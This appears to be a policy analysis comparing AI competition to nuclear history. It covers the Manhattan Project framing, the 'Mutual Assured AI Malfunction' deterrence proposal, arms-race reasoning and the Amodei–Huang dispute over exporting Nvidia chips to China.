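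Wright mostly wanted electricity, and WPLN reports that his department would promote nuclear power, primarily to run AI. WUOT's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* (2025) adds that Wright denied there was a climate crisis and said the country should not be afraid of using energy to win the "AI arms race". In November 2025 President Trump signed an order for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* asks why he compared a science programme to a bomb project when he could have named Apollo or the Human Genome Project.

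The commission wanted AGI, Wright wanted power stations, and Trump's order was about research. Someone who hopes AI will help design better batteries can support the Genesis Mission and still think a race to AGI is reckless. Calling all three a Manhattan Project obscures that disagreement and makes each seem as urgent as building a wartime weapon.

### How the original compares

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942. At its peak it employed nearly 129,000 people, and the FBI checked the background of each of them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

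| | Manhattan Project | American AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Most workers did not know what they were making | Companies advertise their models but guard the weights of the best ones |
| Ownership | The government owned the plants, the material and the bombs | Companies own the data centres and the models |
| End product | A bomb that would explode or fail to | No agreed finishing line |
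| Customers | One government | Businesses, governments and the public |

Private companies took part in the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for a profit of one dollar and gave up any patents. Kuiken's contracts would have a precedent, but no AI company is likely to accept DuPont's terms. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, cites an estimate that the AI business is worth $14 quadrillion, more than a hundred times annual world output. He thinks the figure may be wildly overstated, but even a thousandth of it would be $14 trillion, and he concludes that it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology.

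American AI does not lack money either. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of national output, which would be roughly $120 billion a year today. At the start of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest more than $300 billion that year, much of it in data centres. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the proposed second project as a central, state-led effort to coordinate private ones. Coordination might be useful, but it is a much smaller task than creating an industry from nothing, as the Army did with plutonium.

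Security is a better reason for involving the government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But the government could supply guards, vetting and warnings about hackers without joining a race or owning anything.

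Full wartime secrecy would also have serious drawbacks. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. A project that excluded them would lose some of its best people, perhaps to China. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work on the early atomic years is cited in Hatz's review, add that secrecy can impair an organisation's own deliberations by preventing colleagues from correcting one another.

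The most serious difference may be that AGI has no defined end product. By 1940 physicists in Britain had estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, so the engineers who followed had a target quantity and a way to test whether they had succeeded. Apollo, which Kuiken also mentioned, had an equally clear goal. Congress could spend heavily on AGI for years without being able to tell whether the project had finished or whether the United States had won.

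American scientists joined the Manhattan Project largely for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. An opinion article in Common Dreams points out that this threat had largely faded by the time the project was under way. In 1942 the German army gave up on building a bomb quickly. Allied intelligence officers established in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work at Los Alamos went on. The Americans could not have known in 1942 that the German army had given up, so they were not foolish to start. But the episode is a reason to be wary of racing on a guess about what a rival is doing, and of expecting a race to stop once the reason for it has gone.

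### How nuclear deterrence works

Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, used nuclear history in *Superintelligence Strategy* to argue against an AI Manhattan Project. They picture the government gathering chips and researchers in a desert compound visible to satellites and announcing that it seeks lasting superiority over China. They think China would attack the compound rather than accept that. Their alternative draws on the later years of the Cold War, when the superpowers no longer hoped for a nuclear monopoly.

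Nuclear deterrence between two equals works roughly like this:

1. Each side has nuclear weapons that can reach the other's cities.
2. Some of those weapons would survive a surprise attack.
3. The survivors are enough to do damage that no government would accept.
4. Each side knows all this about the other.
5. So neither side attacks first.

The second step is the hard one. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them. It could still destroy 50 of the attacker's cities with the 50 that remain, and no gain would justify that loss. Strategists call the situation in which both sides can retaliate like this mutual assured destruction, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates it to the late 1950s. The need for weapons that survive a first strike is why missile submarines are so important.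 As OpenAI explains in a paper on international security, their deterrent value depends on how hard they are to find.

A state could escape nuclear deterrence by finding and destroying the other side's weapons, cutting the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or shooting down its missiles. In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy separates the question of whether AI could make any of these possible from whether that would bring dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that a superintelligence would enable such an escape, for example by making the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could not hide.

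### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The three authors call their version of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. It goes as follows:

1. One state starts a project that might produce superintelligence.
2. If it succeeds and keeps control of the machine, it can dominate its rivals. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes.
3. Rivals can discover the project and disable it.
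4. The first state knows this.
5. So it does not make the attempt, or it lets others check that its projects are harmless.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI, as the most worrying project. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of a machine researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year.

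Rivals could respond in stages, starting with spying and moving on to covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to corrupt the training data. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the building, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say the AI superpowers are already in this situation, whether or not anyone has declared it, and that governments only need to recognise it and keep it stable.

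MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attacker after the fact, while MAIM relies mainly on the threat of making an attempt fail. As an invented example, if a rival has a 70 percent chance of noticing a dangerous project in time and then an 80 percent chance of stopping it, each attempt has a 56 percent chance of failing (0.7 × 0.8). That chance of nuclear retaliation would deter almost anyone, but the same chance of losing a data centre might not, because the loser can build another. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.56³, or about 82 percent. Threatening things other than AI would give a state more to lose by trying, but that is ordinary deterrence, to which the vulnerability of data centres adds little.

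A closer precedent is the sabotage of other countries' bomb programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran. Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching, and in 2025, as Horowitz and Kahn note, Israel and the United States bombed the plants at Natanz and Fordow. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Decades earlier, the philosopher Bertrand Russell had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's bomb programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses both cases to show how far fear of a rival can drive people, but the United States attacked neither of these stronger countries, and both developed nuclear weapons.

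The Soviet Union lived through four years of American nuclear monopoly, which the Modern War Institute says people cite as a precedent when they discuss superintelligence. It spied and built its own bomb, but it did not bomb Los Alamos. The three authors could answer that a superintelligence would bring permanent dominance, which a few early bombs did not. That may be right, but then the claim that states "will not sit by quietly" rests on a forecast about superintelligence, since the nuclear record is evidence against it.

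### Would the threat hold?

Deterrence depends first on detection. A very large data centre is easy to find, but from above it looks the same whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spies, and say that at most companies a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough to let spies in. But those companies do not expect to be targets in a war, and a government project that did would be harder to enter. If algorithms keep getting more efficient, the decisive work may also move to sites too small to stand out. A better answer, which they also propose, is inspection, possibly by AI systems that read a site's code and report only whether anyone there is building a forbidden kind of model. Such systems do not exist yet, and Hendrycks and colleagues call them speculative.

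Deterrence also requires defining what would provoke an attack. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but research automation is gradual, and AI may do a third of a company's research one year and two-thirds the next. A rival that acts early would be attacking a business that sells chatbots. If it waits for certainty and progress has sped up tenfold, six weeks of delay would allow more than a year's worth of advances. The paper recommends that governments publish an escalation ladder and gives an example, but the example lists only what the attacker would do at each stage, not what the other side would have to do to provoke it. The paper seems to acknowledge this gap, since it lists "define escalation thresholds" among the "wicked" problems that have no purely technical solution.

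Unlike nuclear deterrence, which is stable when the weapons survive an attack, MAIM works only if the project does not. Proponents of MAIM argue that nobody can shield a data centre, because burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground (six to ten years instead of two) and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. This is persuasive about the building but less so about the model. A developer who keeps copies of the weights in several places would lose chips and time in an attack, but could resume training from the last copy wherever chips were available. Secretly tampering with the weights would do more harm, but only until somebody noticed and restored an older version.

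The authors suggest an understanding not to fortify AI projects, so that the projects stay vulnerable. They model it on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each stayed open to the other's retaliation. The United States left that treaty in 2002.

The scheme is probably most dangerous in its potential for escalation. A country whose submarines are safe can wait out a false alarm, because it will still be able to retaliate later.

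Under MAIM, a state that waits to strike may find that its rival has already finished the project, so a frightened government has a reason to strike early and on poor evidence.

Covert sabotage avoids some of this danger. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which makes sabotage easier to hide, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. But sabotage that goes unnoticed can't serve as a warning, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary bug. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers learn to resist hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missiles is left, and the situation becomes "dangerously unstable".

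Hendrycks and colleagues reply that missile strikes are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. In case they are wrong, they want data centres built far from cities, and they expect nuclear deterrence to keep restraining both sides. They also deny advocating attacks and say they are describing a position states are already in. This is only partly convincing, because they also advise states to expand their ability to launch cyberattacks on AI projects.

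Proponents of MAIM defend it best when they compare it with the alternatives. They argue that a voluntary pause would fail because each side would suspect the other of cheating, and that a Manhattan Project would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. They see the standoff as temporary, a period in which the fear of sabotage gives states a reason to accept verification. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that MAIM is not a way of racing, since it would slow both sides down, though the military language obscures this. The argument is a strong warning about what a conspicuous bid for superintelligence might provoke, but a much weaker reason to expect that nobody will attempt one.

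### Is it an arms race?

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other. Most scholars in Hatz's review do not think the term fits AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy. Horowitz and Kahn expect most applications to be commercial, and even many military ones to be tools that support decisions. When companies in two countries compete to sell a better coding assistant, buyers benefit and neither country is less safe.

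The same scholars accept that there can be an arms race in military AI. Ferguson (2026) describes one in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, arguing that AI is changing who has military power and that American weapons often cost orders of magnitude more than the systems they are up against. A defender who fires a $2 million missile at a $20,000 drone spends 100 times as much as the attacker. That is a good reason to worry about drones and the factories that make them, but it has little bearing on chatbots or AGI. However, military and other AI use the same chips and often the same models, so a government cannot easily race in only one of them.

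Whether the label helps cause the race depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose two states can each either develop AI carefully or race. The figures below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the state choosing the row.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

If a leader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the rival will be careful, being careful is worth 8 on average and racing is worth 7.2. Racing becomes the better choice when that estimate falls below two-thirds. If talk of an arms race lowers it to 60 percent, being careful is worth 6 and racing 6.4, so the leader races even though the technology has not changed.

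Suppose that racing against a careful rival is worth 12 instead of 8, because whoever gets there first wins everything. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, and the label makes no difference. Much of the disagreement over the phrase is about that number. Wright evidently thinks it is high. He told reporters at Los Alamos that it would be "equally harrowing" to come second in AI, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*.

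Talk of an arms race has preceded the race itself at least once. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States sped up its own missile programmes. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles able to reach America. The Soviet Union later built many more, but there were other causes, including the Cuban crisis, so the case shows only that a mistaken belief about a rival can contribute to a real build-up. There is even less evidence of this effect in AI. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*, an essay on LessWrong, compares coverage of frontier AI with the Cold War race, but it assumes that the technology could threaten humanity's existence.

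Other models of competition may fit better, including two in Hatz's review that don't require anyone to believe that AI is a weapon. Barnhart studies the space race, in which the superpowers competed largely for prestige. Stafford and colleagues combine an arms race with a race for patents and find that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

### The president's finger and the chief executive's

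Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026) discusses three parts of the nuclear comparison that she thought analysts had neglected: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing.

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons compares this to the power of someone like Altman or Amodei to release a model. A release doesn't kill multitudes in half an hour, as a nuclear launch can, but one person's decision could lead to harm to millions once other people misuse the model. She finds the comparison helpful to the extent that it shows the danger of leaving so much to one individual. Members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to launch a nuclear first strike, most Americans tell pollsters that they are uncomfortable with that power, and some other nuclear states require more than one person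 to decide.

A chief executive deciding whether to release an AI model differs in several ways from a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. The chief executive answers to a board, investors and courts, whereas nobody has a formal veto over a president's launch order. A president can prevent a launch by refusing to order it, but if one company holds back a model, a competitor may release something similar a few months later. But the usual argument for a president's sole authority is that incoming missiles leave only minutes to respond. Companies face no such deadline, so the case for requiring a second person's approval is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons.

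Gibbons next discusses safety, which has its own literature in the nuclear field. American designers must show that if a warhead's explosives go off by accident at a single point, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion is below one in a million. They can calculate this because they know which accidents to prepare for, such as fires, falls and lightning. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model. Hatz describes a study by Ding of how the United States shared nuclear safety methods with Moscow and Beijing. Ding found that more complex technologies required more trust to share, because each side risked giving away secrets. The same would apply to sharing an AI version of the coded locks that stop unauthorised people from arming a warhead.

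Two aims associated with the Manhattan Project framing would be hard to achieve together. Gibbons wants to create "space and time" for the US government to deal with the threats from advanced AI, while Wright wanted the national laboratories "to work at high speed".

### What has no nuclear counterpart

Gibbons also quotes two experts who argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. The closest parallel may be the Smyth Report, a general account of the bomb project that the US government published within days of Hiroshima. The report taught its readers a good deal of physics, but they would still have needed uranium to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product.

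The argument is strongest for models whose weights are published. A company that lets customers use a model only on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model, so that form of release is reversible, unlike a nuclear launch. In either case, nuclear policy offers little guidance on whether to release a capability to the public, a decision AI companies face every few months.

Some writers still think the nuclear comparison is the best available. In *Foreign Policy* in March 2026, Chakravorti (2026) argued that people should compare AI to nuclear weapons instead of the Industrial Revolution or electrification. He cited similar risks to whole systems, a similar need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. These are mostly facts about the society around a technology, so pointing out that a model is easier to copy than a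 bomb does not answer him. Speculators did buy penny shares in Utah uranium mines in 1954. But investors also lost fortunes on railways and electric utilities, and institutions were no better prepared for those technologies. The reasons to compare AI to the bomb rather than to electrification are therefore brinkmanship and the size of the risk, not speculation or weak institutions, and people disagree about how large the risk is.

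In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode from October, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, the harder and more urgent work is to govern the technology at home before aiming for international frameworks. One domestic measure would be to require a second signature before a model is released, which a country could do without first finding out what its rivals were doing.

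## Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang, 2026: are AI chips like nuclear weapons?

When a country decides which chips to export, it has to consider its rivals, which it doesn't need to do when it requires a second signature before a company releases a model. At the start of 2026 the Trump administration was easing Biden-era restrictions so that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful data-centre chip from an older generation. The US government would take 25 percent of each sale, according to NDTV's *'Lunacy'* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared the sales to arming North Korea, and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, rejected the comparison several times over the following months.

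### From Davos to Stanford

On 20 January, Amodei told an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos that shipping the chips would be a big mistake. "I think this is crazy," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) adds that he ended by joking about bragging that Boeing had made the casings.

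The joke is clearer in Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published later that month. There it answers people who defend the sales on the grounds that they spread the American "tech stack", the layers of hardware and software on which AI runs, and so help America win. For Amodei, that is like selling North Korea the weapons and then boasting about who made the casings. His own argument takes only a few sentences:

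1. Chips, and the tools for making them, are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI.
2. China is several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity.
3. Someone will very likely build a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a vast number of brilliant AI systems working together, within those years.
4. The Chinese government could use it for total surveillance at home and perhaps for conquest abroad.
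5. So the United States should not sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres.

In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang about Amodei's Boeing remark. "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy," Huang replied, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript. Patel then compared computing power to enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which, he said, America would not send abroad. Huang called that "a lousy analogy". NDTV reported the two answers as a single reply to Amodei, but the second was a reply to Patel, whose comparison is more modest because enriched uranium is an ingredient of a weapon and not a weapon itself.

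Patel was also wrong about uranium. Countries regularly export the low-enriched kind for power stations, under safeguards. If chips really were like enriched uranium, the lesson would be to sell them to buyers who accept inspection, and not to ban the trade. (The differences between chips and uranium matter more to the design of an AI inspectorate.)

Huang returned to the subject that spring as a guest speaker at Stanford. He said that a billion people had Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) and that he recommended them to his own children, "but I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, he called the analogy "stupid" and said that nobody who started from it could finish a thought.

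### Did Huang rank AI above nuclear weapons?

In July, the headline *Jensen Huang says sovereign AI development tops nuclear weapons* (Ho, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, seemed to show Huang making a nuclear comparison himself. The article was about the growing market for sovereign AI, which Huang uses to mean a country's own capacity to build and run AI. IANS's *Countries must build their own AI capacity* (2026) reports that he warned governments not to outsource all their intelligence to others.

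The headline probably goes back to a September 2025 podcast. The host, Brad Gerstner, said that rulers seemed to regard AI as at least as important as nuclear technology had been in the 1940s. Huang answered, "Nobody needs atomic bombs. Everybody needs AI," according to a transcript from The Singju Post. He then called AI "modern software" and said that there was no new species on Earth. He was contrasting the two technologies, not ranking them. Universal demand for a technology doesn't make it a greater strategic asset. Even so, Zuhair reported in *"No One Needs Atomic Bombs, Everyone Needs AI"* that Huang had called AI infrastructure "more critical than developing atomic bombs".

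So Huang did not contradict himself at Stanford, but he does describe AI differently to different customers. In the same answer to Gerstner, he said that countries should learn to build models for national security as well as for language and manufacturing. By October 2026 he was travelling across Europe, urging governments to build their own AI, with what *"I am giving you money!"* (Basu, 2026) called a "multibillion-dollar checkbook". If a country needs its own AI for its security, its rivals have reason to care how much AI it has.

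### Four claims in one comparison

"Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" packs several claims into six words. Someone could accept any of them and reject the others.

| Claim | Huang's reply | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer is dangerous | China is an adversary, but talking to it is safer than making an enemy of it | Facts about who uses the chips, and a judgement about intentions |
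| The goods are decisive | Ordinary people use these chips, and China already has enough for anything dangerous | Facts about today's models, and a forecast about later ones |
| The buyer can't get them elsewhere | China makes its own chips and has the energy to run them in bulk | Counting chips |
| The sale can't be undone | Giving up the Chinese market is hard to undo too | Mostly forecasts |

Amodei and Huang come closest to agreeing in their views of China as a buyer of chips. Huang told Patel that China was an adversary and that he wanted the United States to win, but he thought "victimizing" China would make it more hostile. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to talk, and the two countries to agree on what not to use AI for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts such an agreement in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, asking how anyone would verify a promise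 not to use AI for hacking once China had the means.

Huang has also said that the Chinese military will avoid American chips, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese ones. The evidence is against the strong form of this claim. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to public documents, Chinese universities with close ties to the arms industry acquired servers containing Nvidia's A100 chips. The universities may have used the servers for ordinary research, but the risk of depending on an American supplier did not deter them.

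It is harder to say whether the chips are decisive. Patel's example was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that the company let American firms use it to repair their systems before a wider release. Patel argued that more chips would let China reach that level sooner and run far more copies, and that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, and that China already had plenty of it. Anthropic's figures partly support his point about training, since most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But running each copy also takes chips, so a country could have enough to train a dangerous model and too few to use it widely.

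Huang and Patel also made different assumptions about how danger grows. Huang spoke of a threshold that China had "already reached" and passed. Patel denied that there was one and said any extra computing power helps. According to Horowitz and Kahn, nuclear weapons have such a threshold, while the value of AI increases gradually. So Huang was treating chips like fissile material here, even though Patel was the one defending the comparison.

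### How many chips China can make

The claim that China can't get the chips elsewhere is the easiest to check. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei said at Davos that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in chipmaking. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind said the same day that China's technology was only months behind. Both can be right, because a country can be close behind in AI models and far behind in chipmaking. But Huang had told Gerstner that people were wrong to put China two or three years behind, and that it was "nanoseconds" behind.

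Huang told Patel that China can make up for worse chips by connecting more of them. He said China makes 60 percent or more of the world's mainstream chips and has so much electricity that its chips don't need to be efficient. Its most advanced factories use an older process than Nvidia's suppliers, but he said their chips are about as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and which companies used to train most of today's models.

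*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap. But electricity can compensate for bad chips only if China has enough chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres, has studied one of China's largest AI sites, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to estimate that the site had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and supplies its computers with 170 megawatts of power.

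These figures allow a rough test of Huang's argument. To match Colossus 2, Horinger would need about 14 times as many of its current chips and 2.4 gigawatts of power. The power is less than a thousandth of China's generating capacity, but the chips would be far harder to get. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, although its power supply will more than double.

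The comparison covers only two sites, and China could have more of its capacity in smaller data centres, so total production is a better measure. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful.

Memory is a large part of the problem, because AI chips need a special fast kind and export controls restrict China's access to it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but only a ninth of the computing power.

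Huang told Patel that Huawei had just had a record year and had shipped "millions" of chips. That may be true, but computing power also depends on how fast the chips are, and Huang himself promotes speed when he sells his own. In the same conversation he said the United States had 100 times more computing power than anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with China having plenty.

So Huang is probably wrong about quantity, at least until the end of the decade. But China can also get computing power by renting chips in foreign data centres and using them over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* report, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about 12 times the capacity of Horinger, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies have also used smuggled Nvidia chips.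 According to Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), Washington and the American AI labs moved in November 2026 to block smuggling, foreign rental and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones.

Smuggling and renting show that companies can get around a ban. They also suggest that Chinese companies can't get enough chips from Huawei, since otherwise they would probably not bother. A large legal sale would therefore make a real difference. An article on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls. By its calculation, 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 3 million of them equal roughly 37 Horingers. Few H200s may have gone to China so far. When a reporter asked Huang in July whether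 Nvidia had shipped any there, he said, "It doesn't even matter," according to TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia CEO Pledges To Help Japan Build an AI-Powered Future*.

### What nobody can take back

A country that sells a bomb can't get it back, but chips go out of date, and the seller can refuse to supply the better ones the buyer soon wants. What the buyer does with the chips in the meantime is harder to reverse, because a Chinese company that has trained a model can keep the weights after the chips wear out. Amodei's argument depends on this kind of irreversibility and on his forecast that the next few years are critical, since a few million H200s sold in 2026 will matter very little if powerful AI is 20 years away.

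Huang thought that American chipmakers could lose foreign markets to Huawei, and that this loss would also be hard to reverse. Programmers write AI software for particular chips, and he said that half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they have to write for Huawei's chips, future models may run best on those chips, and countries that adopt the models will buy the chips as well. He said that American telecoms firms had lost most of the world market in a similar way.

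Patel was sceptical. He said Tesla and Apple had sold excellent cars and phones in China for years without stopping Chinese firms from making their own, and that Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. Huang replied that changing to another maker's chips is much harder than changing cars. Zvi adds that while chips are scarce, each one that goes to China is one that an American company can't buy. This weakens the commercial case for selling to China as long as demand exceeds supply. Neither Huang nor Amodei offers much evidence that the loss he fears would be permanent.

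The evidence favours Amodei on whether China can make enough chips, which shows that export controls have an effect. Whether that effect justifies the drawbacks depends mainly on what people will be able to do with the chips over the next few years, and comparing them to nuclear weapons implies that we already know this.

### One chip and a hundred thousand

Much of the disagreement arises because Huang and Amodei are talking about different things. Huang is thinking of a product that someone can buy to play games, edit films or model proteins. When Patel said that computing power "enables a weapon of a kind", Huang answered that the same logic would apply to microprocessors, memory chips and even electricity. Amodei is thinking of what a government could do with a huge number of chips running AI systems that don't exist yet.

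A reader of Tom's Hardware commented that one GPU is "like 0.001% of an atomic bomb factory". By that figure, 100,000 GPUs would make a whole factory, which is close to the size of Horinger. The number is a joke, but it illustrates the flaw in Huang's argument about his billion customers. One chip being harmless is no evidence that 100,000 working together are harmless, just as a lump of uranium ore sitting safely on a collector's shelf is no evidence that a bomb is safe.

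The word "GPU" also covers very different products. Most of those billion people have a graphics card in a home computer, while the H200 is a data-centre product that costs tens of thousands of dollars. A government can restrict one and leave the other on sale. In 2018 Steven Pinker cited self-driving cars to cast doubt on Musk's fear of general AI, treating both as "AI". Huang similarly cites gaming cards to dispute the comparison between AI chips and nuclear weapons.

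Amodei left himself open to this reply at Davos by comparing the chips themselves to weapons, which they are not. He is more careful in places in his essay, where he writes of selling "the tools with which to build an AI totalitarian state". Chips are more like tools for making a weapon, and the closest nuclear equivalent is the centrifuge. Comparing chip sales to selling centrifuges would have been more accurate, though fewer people would have repeated it. Huang's answer at Stanford is a good response to the Davos comparison but barely addresses the argument in the essay.

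Huang also objects to the effects of the nuclear comparison, whichever object is being compared. He told Patel that scaring Americans into seeing AI as "somehow a nuclear bomb" would make them hate it, and that the country would suffer as a result. He could be right about this even if all of Amodei's claims were correct, in which case there would be reason to word the warning differently.

### The argument from motive

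Both men have money at stake, and their critics often bring it up. Quartz wrote that Amodei had delivered the warnings in his 2026 essay from "a podium built out of venture capital". Since 2023, people have accused AI companies of gaining from their own warnings in two ways. Warning that AI could end the world makes the companies' products seem very powerful. It may also lead to strict rules that large firms can afford to follow and small rivals can't. Andrew Ng made the second charge in October 2023, when he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some big companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI.

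Huang used the same argument in September 2026. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Axios pointed out that Huang sells more chips if AI grows and governments restrict it less. Miessler (2026) had written in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, after the April podcast, that Huang's paycheck depended on not hearing the other side.

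A speaker's interest matters when we have only their word to go on. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that selling the chips is safe. A neutral expert would say "safe" 90 percent of the time if the sales were safe and 30 percent of the time if they weren't. Hearing that expert say it should raise your estimate to 75 percent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). Someone who makes money from the chips might say "safe" 90 percent of the time in either case. Their statement should neither raise nor lower your estimate, because they would be just as likely to make it if the sales were unsafe.

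So a motive can be a reason to disregard someone's testimony, but it doesn't show that the testimony is false. It also has no bearing on an argument that other people can check, such as one about whether Huawei makes enough chips. When Gerstner raised the charge of self-interest with Huang in 2025, Huang correctly answered that wanting the industry to grow "doesn't make me wrong". The security companies he accused a year later could give the same answer. In April he had agreed that AI would "of course" find bugs in a lot of software, so those companies did not invent the problem they sell protection against.

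People are more credible when they speak against their interest. Nvidia was investing in Anthropic when Amodei attacked its chip sales to China, and a company head rarely rebukes an investor in public. But Amodei also stood to gain, because fewer chips for China means weaker Chinese competitors and less competition for scarce hardware. Zvi speaks more clearly against his interest, since he opposes the sales and discloses that he owns Nvidia shares. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September with a warning that AI could soon destroy humanity, wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt". Giving up a job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that their warning is correct.

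Sincerity may be the wrong thing to argue about. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. Self-interest and belief often go together, since people who believe in a technology start companies to build it, and their income then gives them a reason to keep believing.

At a conference in September, Huang said the safety part of a recent post by Amodei deserved to be taken seriously but that the post's predictions had no scientific basis (龙, 2026, *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”*). He listed earlier forecasts that he said had failed, including one that AI would replace radiologists within five years. He has also called fears of extinction a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). Failed forecasts are a fair reason to trust a forecaster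 less, provided we count the successes too. The radiology example is mixed, because Zvi notes that AI did become better than people at analysing the images, as predicted, while demand for radiologists rose.

Each man's financial interest matters most where his claim is hardest to check. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said, "A ton," which listeners can compare with Epoch AI's estimates. They have no similar way to check Amodei's view that the critical period will very likely fall within the next several years, and his company raises money from investors who hope he is right.

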